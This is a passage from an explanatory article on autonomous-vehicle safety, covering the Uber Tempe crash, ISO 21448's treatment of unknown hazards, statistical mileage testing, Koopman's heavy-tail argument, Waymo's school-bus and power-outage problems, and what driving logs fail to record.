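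The label "other" was a catch-all for objects the system could not identify, so it implied no particular path. Because a car needs some prediction to plan its route, Uber's designers had the system treat these objects as stationary.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and respond without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognized the pedestrian 88 meters away and started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. Uber ran this test itself on the one case it had just studied, so the result is evidence only about that gap in the system.

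Uber had also switched off Volvo's standard emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The braking system only had to detect that she and the car were on a collision course, not infer where she intended to go.

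### Known and unknown scenarios

The Tempe system reported no sensor or system failure. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, where the equipment works as designed but the design is inadequate. ISO (2022) gives the example of an uncommon road sign missing from the specification, which the car can't process properly as a result. Such a gap may be known or unknown at any given time.

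*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains how the standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behavior. Developers change the design until the known hazardous scenarios pose an acceptable risk. They look for unknown ones by driving and by varying the details of simulated scenarios, either systematically or at random. Each hazardous scenario they find becomes known, so engineers can work on it.

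"Known" here means known to the developers, so the Tempe crossing would count as a known hazardous scenario even though the program had no hypothesis for it. The size of each group also reflects the number of scenarios, not their risk, so finding many unusual but harmless scenarios may shrink the unknown group without making anyone much safer.

Developers can't list the scenarios that remain unknown, but they must show by statistical testing that the combined risk is low enough. Suppose the limit is one critical event per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance that it drives m miles without such an event is

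e^(−m / 100 million)

which is 5% for 300 million miles. A car that completes 300 million miles without a critical event has therefore met the limit with 95% confidence. In practice some events will occur, and more miles are needed. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

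The result applies only while the software and driving conditions stay the same. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that a deployed car must keep checking whether the conditions assumed in its testing still hold, for example when visibility gets worse.

Simulation is cheaper than road testing but has a weakness that Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call the "pesticide paradox". If engineers keep fixing faults until a car passes a fixed set of tests, they have removed only the faults those tests can find. ISO 21448 also requires developers to plan before release how they will monitor cars in use, because new hazards may appear and traffic rules may change.

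Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terminology of industry standards still focuses on specifically identified hazards and assumes human supervision. That criticism is only partly fair to ISO 21448, which requires evidence about hazards that nobody has identified. The harder problem is whether finding and fixing hazards one at a time can reduce the remaining risk fast enough.

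### The heavy tail

Koopman argues that the answer depends on how the risk is divided among types of hazard. In an invented example adapted from one of his, two fleets each begin by meeting one new hazard per million miles. Fleet A faces 10 types of hazard and fleet B faces 100,000, and within each fleet every type is equally rare. Engineers fix each type perfectly the first time it appears.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
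|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with one particular type | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types fixed after 10 million miles | about 6 | about 10 |
| Fall in the rate of new hazards | 63% | 0.01% |

If a type appears once every M miles on average, the chance that it has not appeared after m miles is e^(−m/M). The rate of new hazards, which corresponds to the missing mass, therefore falls by the fraction 1 − e^(−m/M). For fleet A, this is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. For fleet B, it is 1 − e^(−0.0001), or 0.01%, even though fleet B's engineers have fixed more types than fleet A's. After a billion miles, fleet A will have almost no new hazards left, while fleet B's rate will have fallen by 1%. Koopman also gets 1% in his version.

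Some hazards are rarer than others. A fleet usually meets the common ones early and improves quickly, then improves more slowly as only the rare ones remain. Koopman calls the distribution of these surprises "heavy-tailed" if there are so many rare types that their combined risk stays important. He puts a question mark after the term on his slide, and the calculation can't establish that hazards on real roads are distributed this way.

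The example also assumes that each fix handles only one type. If every fix in fleet B instead handled 1,000 related types, the 100,000 types would form 100 groups, each appearing once every 100 million miles. The rate of new hazards would fall by about 10% after 10 million miles and by more than 99.9% after a billion. How far a fix generalizes may therefore matter more than the number of hazards. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's argument, accepts that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but adds that cars also need a way to detect surprises.

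Many types of rare situation are likely, partly because ordinary things can combine in ways that change what a car should do. In Koopman's example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole. A car may pass the fixed sign after stopping and checking that the way is clear, but it must wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it around. Even 100 familiar features can form 161,700 groups of three. Most of these groups need no special response, but nobody can test them all on the road.

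Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, however common it is on the road. He adds that every mistake by an automated car is an edge case by definition, unless an equipment defect caused it. This goes too far, because more pictures of people with bicycles might have helped the Tempe system label the pedestrian consistently but would not have changed the rule that discarded her earlier positions.

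### School buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has had to repair how its cars respond to stopped school buses. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a video appeared to show a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 cars in December. The district reported further cases after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation in January 2026.

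Tech Brew (2026) describes school buses as too common to count as edge cases, but they may still be edge cases under Koopman's definition. Either way, the developers knew about the hazard and the correct response to it, so it was not an unknown unknown to them. The difficulty was getting the car to respond correctly every time. Koopman cites a March 2026 article in *Wired* about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that when one network learns the whole task from sensors to steering, engineers may struggle to find the training data that will correct an unwanted behavior. The invented example of the fleets assumes that every hazard disappears after one encounter, which is therefore optimistic even for hazards that everyone understands.

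The second problem arose on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. According to the company, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going, and the outage produced so many requests at once that some answers came late. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively, a change that only another large outage can properly test.

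The cars could recognize each dark traffic light. The delay depended on how many other cars were requesting help, which one car's sensors can't measure. Testing one car at one dark light would not have revealed the problem, however many times engineers repeated the test.

Koopman argues that robotaxis depend on remote workers to handle unusual situations. This works only if the car requests help when it needs to and the worker understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and makes the right decision. During the outage, the cars requested help, but the responses took too long. At Tempe, the system alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. A car that uses detectors of unfamiliar situations to decide when to request help is also subject to those detectors' weaknesses.

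### Fewer crashes, more surprises

Waymo's published safety record is good. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars without a human at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The researchers work for Waymo, and the percentages depend on the choice of human comparison, but that choice alone could not easily explain differences this large. The mileage is too small for a reliable comparison of deaths, since the US average is roughly one death per 80 million miles.

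Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, considers a reduction in total harm only the starting point for judging whether the cars are safe enough. A good average safety record can also hide a repeated failure that has not yet injured anyone, such as passing stopped school buses.

A driverless car can have a low crash rate and still regularly meet new situations, because most of them do not end in a crash. To use invented numbers, if a car met something new every 100,000 miles and one in 1,000 of these encounters injured someone, new situations would cause one injury per 100 million miles. The car could still be much safer than human drivers overall, because it does not get drunk or look at a phone.

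The number of new situations can also rise while the rate per mile falls. If that rate halves but the fleet drives four times as many miles, it will meet twice as many new situations as before. Koopman attributes the growing concern about edge cases to more cars driving more miles in more cities. A new city may also have hazards that no amount of driving in the old one would reveal, such as local driving customs. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes.

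### What driving records leave out

Crash reports and mileage rarely show what a car's software represented. The Tempe data are unusually informative because Uber's system produced explicit labels and predicted paths. If a single network controls the whole task, a log of the car's movements may show that it passed a school bus, but not why. The network might have missed the stop arm, mistaken it for part of the bus, or detected it correctly and predicted that the bus was about to leave. Each problem would need a different fix, and researchers would have to examine or experiment on the network to find out which one occurred.

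Human drivers' crash records don't show what would have happened under different conditions. If drivers slow down in fog, for instance, their records will make fog look safer than it would be for a car that kept its normal speed.

Near misses are the largest gap in the data that driverless cars record. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe onboard recorders that can save a scene when the car makes an emergency maneuver, a driver unexpectedly takes over, or the car stops because it can't safely continue. Each of these triggers requires the car or a person to react, so if a child behind a parked van decides not to step out, the recorder may save nothing and the drive counts as safe.

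Koopman recalls seeing a person beside the road and a dog standing in the middle of it. He slowed down because something seemed wrong, then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that stretched across his path and was too thin for him to see. A log of that drive would record a car slowing down near a dog, but not the leash.
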